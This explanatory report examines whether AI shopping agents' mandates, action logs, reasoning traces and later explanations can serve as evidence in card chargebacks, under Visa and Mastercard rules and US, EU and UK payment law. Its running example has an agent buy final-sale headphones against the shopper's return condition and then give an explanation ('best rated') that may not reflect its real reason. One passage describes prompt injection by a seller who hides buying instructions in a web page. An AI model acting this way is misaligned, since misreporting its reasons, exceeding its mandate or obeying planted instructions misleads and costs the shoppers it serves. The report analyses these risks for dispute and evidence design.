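# AI-generated rationales as evidence in consumer disputes and chargebacks

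## How a disputed card payment is decided, and what records an AI agent leaves

A chargeback is a card payment that the card network reverses after the cardholder disputes it. Cardholders ask for one when a thief used their card, when goods never arrive or differ from their description, or when a merchant charged the wrong amount. The bank that issued the card reviews the complaint first. The merchant can answer with evidence, and the network, usually Visa or Mastercard, rules on the few cases in which neither side concedes.

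That process developed when people did their own shopping. A shopping agent is an AI system that searches, chooses and pays on a person's instructions. The company that runs it is the agent provider. Visa, Mastercard and American Express have built payment systems for these agents. Mastercard and the bank Santander completed Europe's first live agent payment inside a regulated banking framework in March 2026, according to the technology news site TechRound.

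An AI agent can leave a log of what it did before a purchase and an explanation of its choices. Human shoppers seldom leave such an explanation. If the customer later disputes the charge, someone has to decide whether these records count as evidence, how much weight to give them, and which side they support. Those decisions depend largely on how the dispute process treats evidence in general.

### From complaint to ruling

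A chargeback involves the cardholder, the cardholder's bank (the issuer), the card network, the merchant's bank or payment processor (the acquirer), and the merchant. The network moves money between the issuer and acquirer and writes the rules. Visa's June 2024 guide for merchants describes a dispute as mainly an exchange between the issuer and acquirer, with the cardholder and merchant at either end. The AI agent's provider has no role in this process.

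The cardholder complains to the issuer, often through a banking app, and the issuer investigates. Mastercard's *What’s the true cost of a chargeback for businesses?* (2025) says the issuer may temporarily credit the account in the meantime. Mastercard's *2025 state of chargebacks* (2025), based on research by the firm Datos Insights, says British law requires this credit at once.

If the complaint fits a ground that the network recognises, the issuer files the chargeback. Only the issuer can do this, according to Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023). The filing carries a reason code, the network's label for the kind of claim, which determines what evidence counts. Visa sorts its codes into fraud, authorization, processing errors and consumer disputes, and Mastercard's four groups are much the same. An authorization claim means that the merchant failed to get the bank's approval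 for the payment. A cardholder who says "I never agreed to this" is usually making a fraud claim rather than an authorization claim.

When the issuer files a chargeback, the network credits the issuer and debits the acquirer, and the acquirer takes the sum out of the merchant's account. If that account is empty, the acquirer bears the loss.

The merchant can accept this or send a representment, a reply with evidence that the charge was valid. Typical evidence includes proof of delivery, a receipt, or an internet address that matches the customer's. Elavon, an acquirer, warns in its guidance on disputed chip-card payments that verbal agreements and CCTV images do not count. A merchant that uses the payment company Adyen has nine days to answer a Visa dispute over a payment processed locally in the United States or Canada. Adyen's *Visa chargebacks* warns that the merchant cannot add or correct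 anything later. A merchant that wants to rely on an agent's log would have to get it within those nine days from an agent provider it may have no contract with.

Who holds the money during a dispute depends on the card network and the type of claim. Under Mastercard's rules, a representment automatically returns the money to the acquirer. Visa does the same for consumer disputes and processing errors, but in fraud and authorization cases the merchant doesn't get the money back unless it wins.

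If the banks still disagree, the case goes to pre-arbitration, a further exchange between them. In a Visa fraud case, the merchant's reply opens it, and the issuer accepts or declines that reply. In a Visa consumer dispute, the issuer opens it, usually because the cardholder still disputes the charge after seeing the merchant's evidence. With Mastercard, the issuer also opens it, and an acquirer that does not respond within 30 days takes the loss.

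Arbitration is the last stage, and it is more like an audit of the file than a trial. Visa's committee checks the claim and documents against the rulebook and rules against the party that failed to meet the conditions. Mastercard rules on the merit of the filing and checks that the banks processed each earlier round properly. The loser pays the disputed amount plus a fee. Adyen lists Visa's fee as $500. *Stop BFCM chargebacks before they ship*, from Chargeflow, which sells dispute services, gives $600 since April 2025, which looks like the more current figure. The losing bank in a Mastercard case has 45 days to appeal.

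| Stage | Who acts | Who has the money afterwards | Typical time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and first chargeback | Cardholder, then issuer | Issuer, which may already have credited the cardholder | Visa: usually 120 days from purchase or expected delivery, according to Chargeflow |
| Representment | Merchant, through the acquirer | Merchant's side, except in Visa fraud and authorization cases | Visa: 9 or 18 days for the merchant, according to Adyen. Mastercard: 45 days for the acquirer, according to Elavon |
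| Pre-arbitration | Issuer and acquirer | The side that prevails, unless the case goes on | Visa: 30 days to file and 30 to respond, according to Chargeflow. Mastercard: 45 and 30, according to Elavon |
| Arbitration | Network | The winner | 10 days to escalate, on both networks |

### How many disputes there are, and who wins them

Mastercard reports that Datos Insights projects 286 million chargebacks worldwide in 2026, worth $36.9 billion, and 359 million in 2029, worth $46.1 billion. Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019 (Visa, 2026). None of these figures separates out purchases made by AI agents. According to TechRound, the Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade body, has warned that agents could overwhelm the system if they repeat mistakes such as duplicate orders.

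The average chargeback in the United States is $110. Merchants spend more than that to handle one, averaging $46 in outside fees and $82 in internal costs, according to Escalent's *Chargebacks* (2026), a white paper that Mastercard sponsored. A US issuer spends about $9 to $10 on each dispute, which pays for very little staff time, but an AI agent's log of a single shopping trip can run to many pages.

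Mastercard also reports that about 26% of US disputes end before they become chargebacks, because the cardholder remembers the purchase, the merchant refunds it or the bank writes it off. Issuers win another 64%, roughly half of them because the merchant never contests the chargeback. Merchants win 8% through representment, and only 2% go on to pre-arbitration or arbitration. By these figures, merchants win about one in five of the chargebacks they contest. US merchants in the same study put their success rate at 54%, and Mastercard acknowledges that banks view their own record more favourably. Escalent's finding that nine in ten cases end in the consumer's favour is closer to the banks' figures. Whichever estimate is right, a person or program at the issuer will nearly always be the first to read an agent's records and will usually be the last.

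### How a shopping agent buys something

Suppose a shopper asks an agent for returnable noise-cancelling headphones that cost less than $200. The agent buys a $189 pair that is final sale, so the merchant will not take it back. The pair had appeared in the search results as a sponsored listing, which means the seller pays for its position. When the shopper asks why the agent chose that pair, the agent answers that the pair was the best rated.

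Such an agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot open a web page or pay for anything by itself, so the software around it does those things and feeds the results back to the model. This repeats until the order is complete.

The loop starts when the shopper types a request. The shopper may already have given the system a card and standing limits. For example, Visa's Intelligent Commerce lets users set spending limits and upload a card, and the system replaces the card number with a token, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*. The records from this step can include the text of the request, the settings and, in some systems, a signed statement of what the shopper allowed.

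Next, the model writes a search query, and the software runs it and returns a page of results as text. The software can keep both the query and the page. A good log could show whether the word "sponsored" appeared next to the $189 pair on the page, and whether it was still there after the page was converted to text for the model.

The model then outputs short structured requests, known as tool calls, for further actions such as opening a product page, reading the returns policy or adding an item to the basket. The software carries out each call and can store it with the time and the result. If the agent never opened the returns policy, a complete log will contain no call to open it.

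Before it picks a product, the model often writes out some reasoning, such as weighing price against ratings or noting a condition it has to meet. The agent provider may keep this text. Finally, the software sends the payment token to the merchant, and the purchase leaves the same records as any card sale, an order confirmation and the issuer's approval.

The shopper's role in that last step varies. Visa's *Rise of agentic commerce* (2025) describes a progression from agents that recommend, to agents that start a payment for the user to confirm, to agents that make low-risk purchases alone within tight limits. Visa placed the 2025 market at the confirming stage. Confirmation helps show consent because the shopper had a chance to see the basket. Without it, the evidence of consent dates from the original request. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons,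 gives the example of an agent that watches a marketplace until a product reaches a target price. The shopper takes no active part after the agent takes over, and the purchase may follow days or weeks later. By then the shopper may not recognise the charge. Even without agents, 48% of consumers have at some point disputed a legitimate charge by mistake, according to Mastercard.

### Four kinds of record

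An agent's purchase can produce four records that bear on a dispute, and they differ in who wrote them and when.

| Record | Who writes it | When | What it could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Software drafts it, and the shopper approves it with a digital signature | Before the agent starts, or at checkout | What did the shopper allow? |
| Action log | The software around the model | During the purchase, step by step | What did the agent receive, read and do? |
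| Reasoning trace | The model | Before it acts | What did the model write down as it was choosing? |
| After-the-fact explanation | The model | When somebody asks, perhaps weeks later | What reason does the agent give now? |

A mandate can only show whether a purchase broke the terms it records. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a proposed standard for these records, covers terms such as a price limit, a preferred merchant and refundability, according to *The Next AI Frontier*, a briefing from another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine. The headphones purchase plainly breaks the mandate if it includes both the $200 limit and the return condition, but looks compliant if the software copied over only the price limit.

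The action log is the record most like ordinary business evidence, because conventional software stores events as they happen and doesn't rely on the model's account of them. The log can show that the agent opened a page with "final sale" on it, but not whether or how much those words affected the agent's choice.

The agent's rationale consists of its reasoning trace and its after-the-fact explanation. The model generates both as text, but the trace dates from the time of the choice. The model writes an explanation such as "It was the best rated" later, as a new answer based on whatever material is then available to it, which may not include its earlier reasoning.

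People who write about agent disputes often fail to distinguish between these records. Eaton (2026), in *Agentic Commerce*, expects AI purchases to leave customer instructions, purchase constraints, approval history and the logic behind the decision, and thinks this detail could become powerful evidence for merchants. Eaton runs Chargebacks911, which sells dispute services. Software can capture the first three directly, but the fourth is the model's own account and needs a different kind of checking. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a vendor's newsletter, distinguishes more carefully between three things that dispute files now lack: what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted the constraints, and why it chose one option over another. A mandate or a log can supply the first, but only the rationale directly answers the other two, for which the log offers clues.

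Three technical terms come up whenever people argue about such records.

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing even one letter produces, in practice, a different one. Anyone with a trustworthy copy of the hash from the day of the purchase can therefore detect a later edit to the log, which makes the log tamper-evident. The hash cannot prevent the edit or show that the log was accurate in the first place.

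A digital signature is a code that a program computes from a record and a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact record. The signature does not prove that the contents are true or that the signer read them.

An explanation is faithful when it reports the factors that produced the choice. It can be correct about the product without being faithful. The $189 headphones may have had the highest rating in the results, but the agent may have picked them because the sponsored listing came first.

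### Three disputes over one pair of headphones

The shopper could take the purchase to the issuer in three ways, and each would call for different evidence.

"I did not authorise this" is a claim about permission, so somebody has to establish whether the agent acted within the authority the shopper gave it. Davis Wright Tremaine calls this a threshold question, and one that courts have yet to work through for autonomous AI systems. The shopper did send the agent to buy headphones, and the price was within the limit, but the purchase broke a condition the shopper had set. The natural record to check is the mandate, and comparing it with the logged request shows whether the mandate left anything out. The agent's reason for choosing the pair hardly matters, since even an excellent reason would not widen the permission.

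The complaint "This is not what I asked for" fits the existing process worst, because the merchant shipped exactly what the order specified, on time and at the stated price. Eaton describes the same problem with a television that meets the stated size and budget but that the customer decides was the wrong choice, and observes that everyone involved can reasonably argue that nothing went wrong. The shopper has a stronger case with the headphones, because the agent missed an explicit condition and not just a taste. The log could show whether the final-sale notice was on a page the agent read, and the reasoning trace might show that the model referred to the notice and went ahead anyway. The later explanation, "best rated", does not address returns. Even if the records prove that the agent made a mistake, the chargeback process can only move the loss between the issuer's side and the merchant's,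 and has no step that charges the agent provider.

A claim that an item is "not as described" compares the goods with the merchant's description. If headphones were listed as noise cancelling and are not, the shopper has a conventional claim, and the agent's reasons for choosing them are irrelevant. The agent's log may still be valuable because it can contain a copy of the listing from the day of purchase, and the merchant may have edited the page since. The claim is harder to make if the headphones work but the agent told the shopper they were returnable when they were clearly marked final sale on the merchant's page. The false description came from the agent, so the merchant can answer the chargeback with its own accurate listing.

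## What payment rules and consumer law now accept as proof

Card network rules and consumer law determine whether the merchant's accurate listing, or any other document, defeats the shopper's claim. The network rules bind the banks and determine who keeps the money after a chargeback. Consumer law gives the shopper rights against the bank that network rules cannot take away. Neither requires an AI agent's reasons as evidence, although Visa has begun to include agents in its rules.

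### Visa's rules for agent purchases

In the 24 October 2026 edition of Visa's rulebook, section 4.1.23 covers "Agentic Platform Requirements". In the April 2024 edition, it covered a product called Visa Mobile (Visa, 2024). The agentic requirements follow a framework that Visa released on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026).

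Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) describes each rule in the section. An agent provider must get the cardholder's consent and check their identity before the agent stores a card or acts on an instruction, and every instruction must have an expiry date (rule 4.1.23.3). The agent may buy only within the criteria the cardholder set, and it pays with a token (4.1.23.4). An order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days from the processing date (4.1.23.8). Rule 4.1.23.10 makes the cardholder responsible for whatever the agent provider does, "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction" (quoted by TinyFish).

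These duties produce useful evidence of whether the agent had permission to buy. If the shopper's instruction to buy headphones expired on 30 November and the agent ordered on 2 December, the two dates are enough to show that the agent had no valid instruction, whatever its reason for ordering.

The 120-day minimum can be too short. Cardholders usually have 120 days to dispute a purchase, sometimes counted from the expected delivery date, and the merchant replies after that. An agent provider could delete the confirmation on day 121 without breaking the rule, before the merchant needs it to answer a late dispute. Chargeflow advises merchants to keep their own confirmation for at least 120 days, but keeping it longer would be safer.

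Rules 4.1.23.4 and 4.1.23.10 also conflict in a case like the headphones. If the shopper's criteria included returns, the agent broke the first rule by buying a final-sale pair, yet the second still makes the shopper responsible for the purchase. Visa can disqualify a provider from its programme, but that does not get the shopper's $189 back. The shopper may have a claim outside Visa's rules. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a client alert from the US law firm Goodwin, points out that a provider can comply with the network rules and still face a customer's claim for breach of contract or for exceeding its authority.

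Section 4.1.23 contains no dispute procedure, and Visa does not tell issuers how to weigh the cardholder's responsibility in a particular case. According to TinyFish, the public dispute guides also have no reason code for agents, no field for the contents of a mandate, no category for evidence of how an agent interpreted its limits, and no standard for submitting a trace of its decision. A merchant may attach such material to a representment, but no public rule specifies how the issuer should treat it. Visa omits proprietary information and some security details from the public edition, so banks may have instructions that outsiders cannot see.

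More rules are probably coming. PPC Land's *Visa builds payment infrastructure for AI agents to shop on your behalf* reports that Visa is developing dispute, chargeback and fraud rules for agents. Visa's consulting arm has written that purchases with no human present need new models for liability and for verifiable records of intent. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards behind card payments, is working on a way for the parties to a payment to see what the consumer authorised an agent to do. The issuer would then see the shopper's permission, which differs from the agent's reasons for a purchase.

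### Which evidence answers which claim

Until new rules arrive, disputes over agent purchases go through the ordinary reason codes. Four of them matter most for the headphones. Visa's 10.4 covers fraud in purchases made without the physical card, and Mastercard's 4837 covers the same kind of claim. Visa's 13.3 covers goods that are not as described, which Mastercard handles under 4853, a broader code for cardholder disputes.

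Chargeflow's *User Consent in Agentic Payments* (2026) matches likely agent disputes to the existing codes and suggests the merchant's best evidence for each.

| What happened | Visa code | Mastercard code | Merchant's best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shopper does not recognise an order that was within the limits | 10.4 | 4837 or 4863 | Time and scope of the permission, the agent's credential, order history, proof of delivery |
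| The agent exceeded its limits | 10.4 | 4837 | A record of the basket the shopper approved |
| The agent chose the wrong item within its limits | 13.3 | 4853 | The listing at the time, a matching order confirmation, the return policy shown |
| The agent had to interpret a vague instruction | 10.4 or 13.3 | 4837 or 4853 | The recorded instruction and the approved basket |
| The agent kept ordering after the shopper withdrew permission | 13.2 | 4841 | The time of withdrawal compared with the time of the order |
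| Somebody hijacked or impersonated the agent | 10.4 | 4837 | Results of the agent identity check and of order screening |

The last column contains no rationale of any kind. It does contain mandates and logged instructions, along with ordinary delivery and sales records.

The shopper's wording largely determines which row applies, so a choice they may make in a few seconds in a banking app matters.

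Visa also accepts evidence that meets a standard called Compelling Evidence 3.0, but only for disputes under code 10.4. The merchant must find two earlier purchases, each between 120 and 365 days old, that the cardholder did not dispute. Both must share at least two pieces of data with the disputed order, including the IP address or the device's identifier. A match suggests that the usual customer placed the order, because a thief would seldom be using the victim's device.

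Visa loosened the formula for disputes processed from 24 October 2026, so the earlier purchases no longer have to come from the same merchant. Chargeflow, relying on published summaries of the rule, says a token linked to the card may now count as the same card, and a login with an agent provider can count as matching data. Since April, merchants have also been able to send this evidence through Order Insight, a Visa tool that shows banks the details of a purchase and can clear up confusion before a dispute starts.

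The change should help merchants defend agent purchases, but it doesn't require anyone to check the agent's limits. Suppose the shopper had used the same agent to buy a kettle in March and a lamp in May, and contested neither. If the data match, the headphones merchant has good evidence in November that the order came from the real customer's agent. The earlier purchases don't show whether that customer asked for returnable headphones.

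Chargeflow separates three questions, whether the cardholder authorised the agent, whether the agent was genuine, and whether the order fell within the mandate. Compelling Evidence 3.0 helps answer at most the first two. A shopper with a valid mandate and a long history of using the agent could therefore lose a fraud claim over an order that plainly broke the mandate.

### Why device evidence points to the agent provider

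Merchants defending against fraud claims have traditionally relied on the customer's IP address, device and browsing history. A shopping agent often runs on its provider's servers, so the merchant's website records details of those servers instead of the customer's device. The website may also have no browsing history, because the agent assembled the order directly.

Two strangers who use the same agent may appear to share a location and a device, and one shopper who buys by hand in March and through an agent in November may look like two people. Chargeflow says this is why Compelling Evidence 3.0 has been hard to use for agent orders. Chargeflow lists no change to the requirement for a matching IP address or device, so the looser October formula may help most where the earlier purchases also went through the agent.

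The same problem arises at checkout under 3-D Secure, the standard system for checking an online cardholder's identity. The issuer's software can analyse up to 150 pieces of data, including location, browser settings and behaviour. According to FBT Gibbons, it flags agents as suspicious because their internet addresses belong to data centres and it detects no typing or screen activity. The software then requires further proof, such as a code sent by text message, which the agent cannot receive, and the payment times out. A completed check normally moves the fraud loss from the merchant to the issuer, so a merchant that accepts the agent's order without one gives up that protection.

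The networks' agent programmes replace these signals with the agent's own credentials. Visa's *Security and Trust* describes tokens tied to a specific agent, and transaction identifiers that let banks tell agent purchases from others. Visa's European programme uses passkeys, cryptographic keys that replace passwords, to link each payment to a verified user and an explicit instruction. *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, from the payment processor Worldpay, says that the issuer generally carries the fraud risk if the agent identifies itself properly and uses a valid token, and that no special liability shift for agents exists yet.

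These credentials are better evidence of who was buying than an IP address, but how well they show what the shopper agreed to depends on what the shopper saw. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched for some US subscribers on 13 November 2026, asks the user to approve each purchase with a biometric check such as Face ID. According to Chargeflow's account of the terms, that approval covers the merchant, items, amount and delivery details shown before checkout, a list that does not include return terms. Approving the headphones this way would be strong evidence that the shopper agreed to buy that pair at $189, but much weaker evidence that they agreed to a final sale.

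Goodwin recommends that agent providers and merchants keep a record of what the consumer reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions. It considers a voice prompt or a ticked box inadequate.

### Mastercard's public rules

Mastercard's public rules gave issuers less guidance, at least in spring 2026. FBT Gibbons found that the company's Transaction Processing Rules did not mention agents. Mastercard had instead put its agent requirements into product programmes. Its Agent Pay service issues tokens tied to registered agents. Verifiable Intent, a record format introduced with Google in March, links the cardholder's permission and instructions to the agent's dealings with the merchant. Such programmes can generate good evidence, but they do not settle how issuers should assess it.

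The general rules fit purchases by AI agents awkwardly. Card networks distinguish between payments that the cardholder starts and payments that the merchant starts under earlier permission, such as a subscription renewal. Mastercard requires a merchant-started payment to carry a Trace ID, which links it to an original payment in which the customer passed an identity check. If the agent finds the headphones at a shop the customer has never used, the customer is absent when the agent pays, and there is no earlier payment to that shop for a Trace ID to link to.

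An issuer handling a 4837 claim therefore has to work from rules about stored cards, identity checks and ordinary disputes. FBT Gibbons sees a significant contrast with Visa, whose express rule makes the cardholder responsible in principle. The difference may be smaller in practice, because Visa's issuers also lack public instructions for cases where the agent ignored a condition.

### US law on debit and credit cards

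A shopper who loses a dispute under the card network's rules may still have rights against the bank. In the United States, those rights depend on the type of card.

Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from a consumer's account. It treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave access to the account, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

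That exclusion disadvantages consumers who use agents. Goodwin reads it to mean that the law presumes a transfer authorised even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. FBT Gibbons gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. Because the consumer gave the agent access and a general task, the transfer may well count as authorised. On this reading, a shopper who linked a debit card could produce a signed mandate requiring free returns and still lose the dispute. A message to the bank withdrawing the agent's access, sent before the purchase, would help. Withdrawing access only in the agent's app may not be enough.

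Under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, a payment is unauthorised only if the person who used the card lacked "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. Apparent authority exists when a person's conduct reasonably leads others to believe that an agent may act for that person. A shopper who links a card to an AI agent and sends it shopping has arguably given it apparent authority, even if the shopper privately told it to avoid final-sale goods, because the merchant sees an agent with a working credential and has no way to know about that instruction.

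Lawyers disagree about how settled this is. Goodwin considers it largely settled that the user, rather than the bank, is responsible. FBT Gibbons is more cautious about Regulation E, and Chargeflow notes that regulators have not applied either definition to AI agents. Goodwin's reading follows the text closely, and a shopper deciding whether to link a card would be safer to assume it will hold. But both regulations refer to a "person", and a program is not a person, so a bank would have to treat the agent provider as the person who received access.

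Regulation Z also lets credit card users dispute a charge, even if they authorized it, when they did not accept the goods or the seller did not deliver them as agreed. This right does not cover complaints about the quality of goods they have accepted. Regulation E gives debit card users no equivalent right, so they have to rely on the network's chargeback rules or on the merchant.

Goodwin expects some shoppers to use this right for buyer's remorse. Shoppers who dislike what the agent chose have an incentive to describe the problem as one of acceptance or delivery. If the issuer credits them, the merchant bears the loss in practice. A copy of the listing and proof of delivery would usually be better evidence than the agent's explanation, because such a claim depends on what the merchant promised and sent.

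The agent's reasons become more important when the shopper pursues the agent provider instead of the bank. Goodwin thinks courts will have to decide these cases individually, looking at "what the user said, what the agent understood, and what records exist." Its example is a flight booking that meets every stated requirement but leaves one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch the connection. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implicit condition. If a reasoning trace is faithful, it might help establish what the agent "understood" by showing that the model identified the short connection but did not act on it, or never considered it.

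### The European and British rule on recorded payments

When a customer denies having authorised a payment, Article 72 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires the bank to show that the payment passed its identity check, that the bank recorded it accurately, and that no technical fault affected it. Even then, the recorded use of a card or other payment instrument is not necessarily enough by itself to prove that the customer authorised the payment. Regulation 75 of the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 contains the same rule in nearly the same words.

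US statutes also require the bank to prove authority, but a consumer who gave an agent access to a debit account has already supplied most of that proof. Article 72 leaves the consumer more room to argue. If the bank's records of an agent purchase show a valid token and a passkey check, the consumer can accept that the records are accurate and still argue that the permission did not cover that payment.

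"Not necessarily sufficient" is still a modest protection. It prevents the bank from treating its record as automatically conclusive, but a court may find that record persuasive in a particular case. The obvious further evidence is the mandate or the logged request. Neither provision excludes an agent's explanation or gives it special standing.

Under PSD2, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. In the headphones example, the bank could argue that the shopper consented to pay for headphones under $200, and that the return condition concerned the purchase and is therefore between the shopper and the agent provider. That argument is stronger if the shopper confirmed the payment at checkout than if the agent paid alone under a standing permission.

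Consumers in the EU and the UK may not need to win a dispute, because they can generally cancel an online purchase from a business within 14 days without giving a reason. A seller cannot remove that right by calling the item final sale. However, buyers lose the right if they unseal goods that are unsuitable for return for hygiene reasons, an exception that a seller of in-ear headphones might try to invoke.

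The European Commission proposed another consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it, so it does not yet apply to disputes.

### The three headphones disputes under these rules

A cardholder's claim that they did not authorise a purchase would normally go to the issuer under Visa 10.4 or Mastercard 4837. Chargeflow's two guides suggest different responses for Visa purchases. In the liability guide, the company tells merchants to prove that the order came from a registered agent provider, because the cardholder is responsible for what that provider does. In the consent guide, it treats an order outside the limits as unauthorised and advises that refunding it may cost less than contesting the dispute. Visa offers no public instructions, so both readings are plausible. US law favours the first, especially for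 debit cards. In Europe, the bank has to produce more than the payment record.

The agent's reasons would seldom change that result unless somebody had hijacked the agent. A dishonest seller can hide instructions in a web page telling visiting agents to buy its product, which is known as prompt injection. If the reasoning trace refers to such an instruction, an apparent mistake by the agent starts to look like fraud by a third party. The action log would be better proof because it may contain the hidden text itself, but somebody might think to look for that text only after reading the trace.

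The complaint "This is not what I asked for" fits Visa's 13.3 or Mastercard's 4853, but the shopper's position is weaker than it may seem because the merchant advertised a final sale and delivered one. A US credit card user could argue that they had not accepted the goods, but would struggle to do so after opening the box and using them. The mandate shows that the agent made a mistake, but this helps against the merchant mainly if the merchant received the return condition with the order.

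A rationale can hurt the person who relies on it. Suppose the agent wrote in its trace, in effect, that the headphones were final sale but had an excellent rating. The shopper may see this as proof of the agent's error, but the merchant can use it to show that its notice was clear enough for the agent to read. The sentence probably helps the merchant in a chargeback, where the agent provider is not a party, but it would be among the shopper's best evidence in a claim against the provider.

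A "not as described" claim over headphones that do not cancel noise uses the same codes. The shopper should win under either network's rules, and a US credit card user can also argue that the seller did not deliver as agreed.

The agent's explanation could matter if the agent gave the shopper a false description. For example, an agent might describe headphones as returnable when, according to the merchant's page, they are not. The error may come from product data that the merchant sent directly to the agent, which can differ from the public page, even though people would naturally blame the model. If the explanation attributes the claim to the merchant's data, the shopper would have a reason to ask for the logged copy. If that copy contains the claim, the false description came from the merchant.

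### What public figures show about agent disputes

The card networks' dispute totals do not separate out agent purchases, so it is hard to judge from them how these rules work in practice. Chargeflow, which advertises a network of 20,000 merchants, illustrates the effect of agent orders with hypothetical dispute rates, labelled as such, of 3% and 6%, against 0.6% for other orders. The card networks' monitoring programmes, which penalise merchants with too many disputes, also make no separate allowance for agent purchases.

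One reason may be that agents still make few payments. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said in September 2026 that people were adopting AI for shopping but not yet for paying (PYMNTS, *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t*, 2026). In a May survey of 2,065 US adults by Visa and the Harris Poll, cited by Chargeflow, 23% trusted generative AI to handle payments for them.

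Better evidence exists on how often agents choose badly. In November, Visa (2026) published a benchmark in which 22 AI models attempted 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a television for a customer whose needs the model first had to discover in conversation. A model was supposed to buy nothing if no product fitted. The models failed 42.8% of the runs, with the best passing 82.2% and the worst 28.9%. Those failure rates are high for software that spends people's money, but they can't be used as a dispute rate, because shoppers keep many imperfect purchases and dispute some that followed their instructions exactly.

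Better counts of disputes over AI agents' purchases are becoming possible. Visa's identifiers for these purchases would let it track the disputes separately. Since September, Mastercard has been testing a score in the United States that estimates the likelihood that an agent started a transaction. Counts based on that score would be rougher, because they would include some purchases people made themselves and miss some made by agents.

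## The case for accepting an agent's log and explanation as evidence

Some lawyers and payment firms think that whoever decides a dispute should consider the agent's log and explanation, although current rules do not require it. They argue that an agent records far more than a human shopper does, and that nobody can settle a dispute over a misread instruction without knowing how the agent read it. If the explanation looks unreliable, the decision-maker can give it little weight.

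### Who wants these records, and why

*Retailers need to respond to the rise of agentic AI in commerce*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, warns that retailers may need "granular evidence" of an agent's decision-making to defend a dispute. Under English law an AI system cannot be a party to a contract, so a sale binds the shopper only if the agent acted within its actual or apparent authority. A retailer may struggle to prove that authority afterwards if the instruction passed through several systems.

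Goodwin reaches a similar view by considering disputes between the shopper and the agent provider. Settings can't cover every contingency, so the agent has to fill gaps, and Goodwin advises providers to state how much discretion it has when it does so. If the shopper had asked only for "good headphones under $200", the mandate would not mention returns, and a court judging whether the agent acted reasonably would want to know whether the agent had considered them.

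TinyFish gives the example of an agent that books the wrong flight because it interpreted "under $500 at travel merchants" differently than the user intended. The records Visa requires would show a valid purchase within the limit but would not explain the mistake.

Firms that sell dispute services are the most enthusiastic about this evidence. In Financial IT's *Chargebacks911 Warns AI Agents Are Creating a New Era of Dispute Risk* (2026), the company's technology chief, Donald Kossmann, calls what agents produce "more consistent, more data-rich, and more auditable" than human behaviour, provided merchants capture it. The same release promotes a Chargebacks911 product for doing so. Justt's *Agentic Commerce Chargebacks and Solving the Evidence Gap* lists evidence that merchants now lack, including whether the agent interpreted its instructions correctly, and invites them to book a demo.

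These firms gain if merchants believe that disputes need more evidence, so their enthusiasm proves little, but their practical advice is more informative. For a claim that the agent bought the wrong thing, Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Chargebacks* (2026) recommends also submitting the customer's instruction and the options shown to the agent, which a mandate or an action log could supply. Neither this paper nor the company's consent guide tells merchants to submit the agent's reasoning, and the representment template has no place for it. Chargeflow leaves it out even though the company takes 25% of what it recovers and would profit from any exhibit that persuaded issuers. Merchants may be unable to get reasoning traces, but the advice still supports the log much more than the explanation.

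New record formats differ on whether to keep the agent's reasoning. The Green Sheet's *A-Comm Technologies opens public comment on evidence standard for agentic commerce* (2026), a company press release, promises a record of "what an agent did and why". The steps it lists include the shopper's intent, the basket and the payment, but no separate entry for the agent's reasons. A-Comm calls its protocol a witness and lets others decide how much weight the record deserves. Veridic's *Evidence Envelope Specification* (2026), a small open proposal, does provide for reasoning, but it stores a hash of the trace, so the record need not contain the text.

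### What a reasoning trace could add to a receipt

The receipt for the headphones shows one pair, $189, a date and perhaps the words "final sale", but it doesn't show which mistake the agent made.

If the trace shows that the agent noted the pair was final sale and then decided to buy it, the agent seems to have overridden the shopper's condition. If nothing about returns appears in the trace, the condition may have been lost before the agent compared products, perhaps because the software shortened the request. A line such as "returns accepted within 30 days" would suggest that the agent misread the page or received false product data.

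The "final sale" line has some value as evidence even if the trace does not accurately reflect the model's reasoning. A model is unlikely to mention the merchant's notice unless the notice was in its input, although it could guess such a common phrase. The line is therefore fairly good evidence of what the model was shown, which the log can confirm. It is weaker evidence of why the model went ahead. A trace that does not mention the notice is even weaker evidence that the model never saw it, because the model may have read the notice without writing about it.

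In Britain, the same argument could help the shopper against the merchant. Retailers there must communicate cancellation rights and returns policies and ensure that consumers understand them. Pinsent Masons thinks that telling the agent is probably not enough, and that regulators may ask whether the consumer actually knew. A trace showing that the agent saw the notice and a log showing that it never passed the notice on would support the shopper's claim that they didn't know.

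### Weighing weak evidence instead of excluding it

Supporters can concede that an agent's explanation is often poor evidence. They argue that a competent decision-maker still does better with it, because they can adjust for its weakness.

Suppose, for example, that the decider thinks the rating and the sponsored position are equally likely to have led the agent to the $189 pair. Suppose also that agents say "it was the best rated" 80% of the time when the rating was the cause, and 70% of the time when the position was. The explanation should then raise the decider's estimate that the rating was the cause from 50% to only 53%.

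The "final sale" line can be much stronger evidence. Suppose the decider again starts with a 50% estimate, this time that the notice reached the model. If traces mention such a notice in 60% of the cases where it arrived and 3% of those where it did not, the line should raise the estimate to about 95%. A rule against all rationales would exclude this line along with the nearly worthless "best rated".

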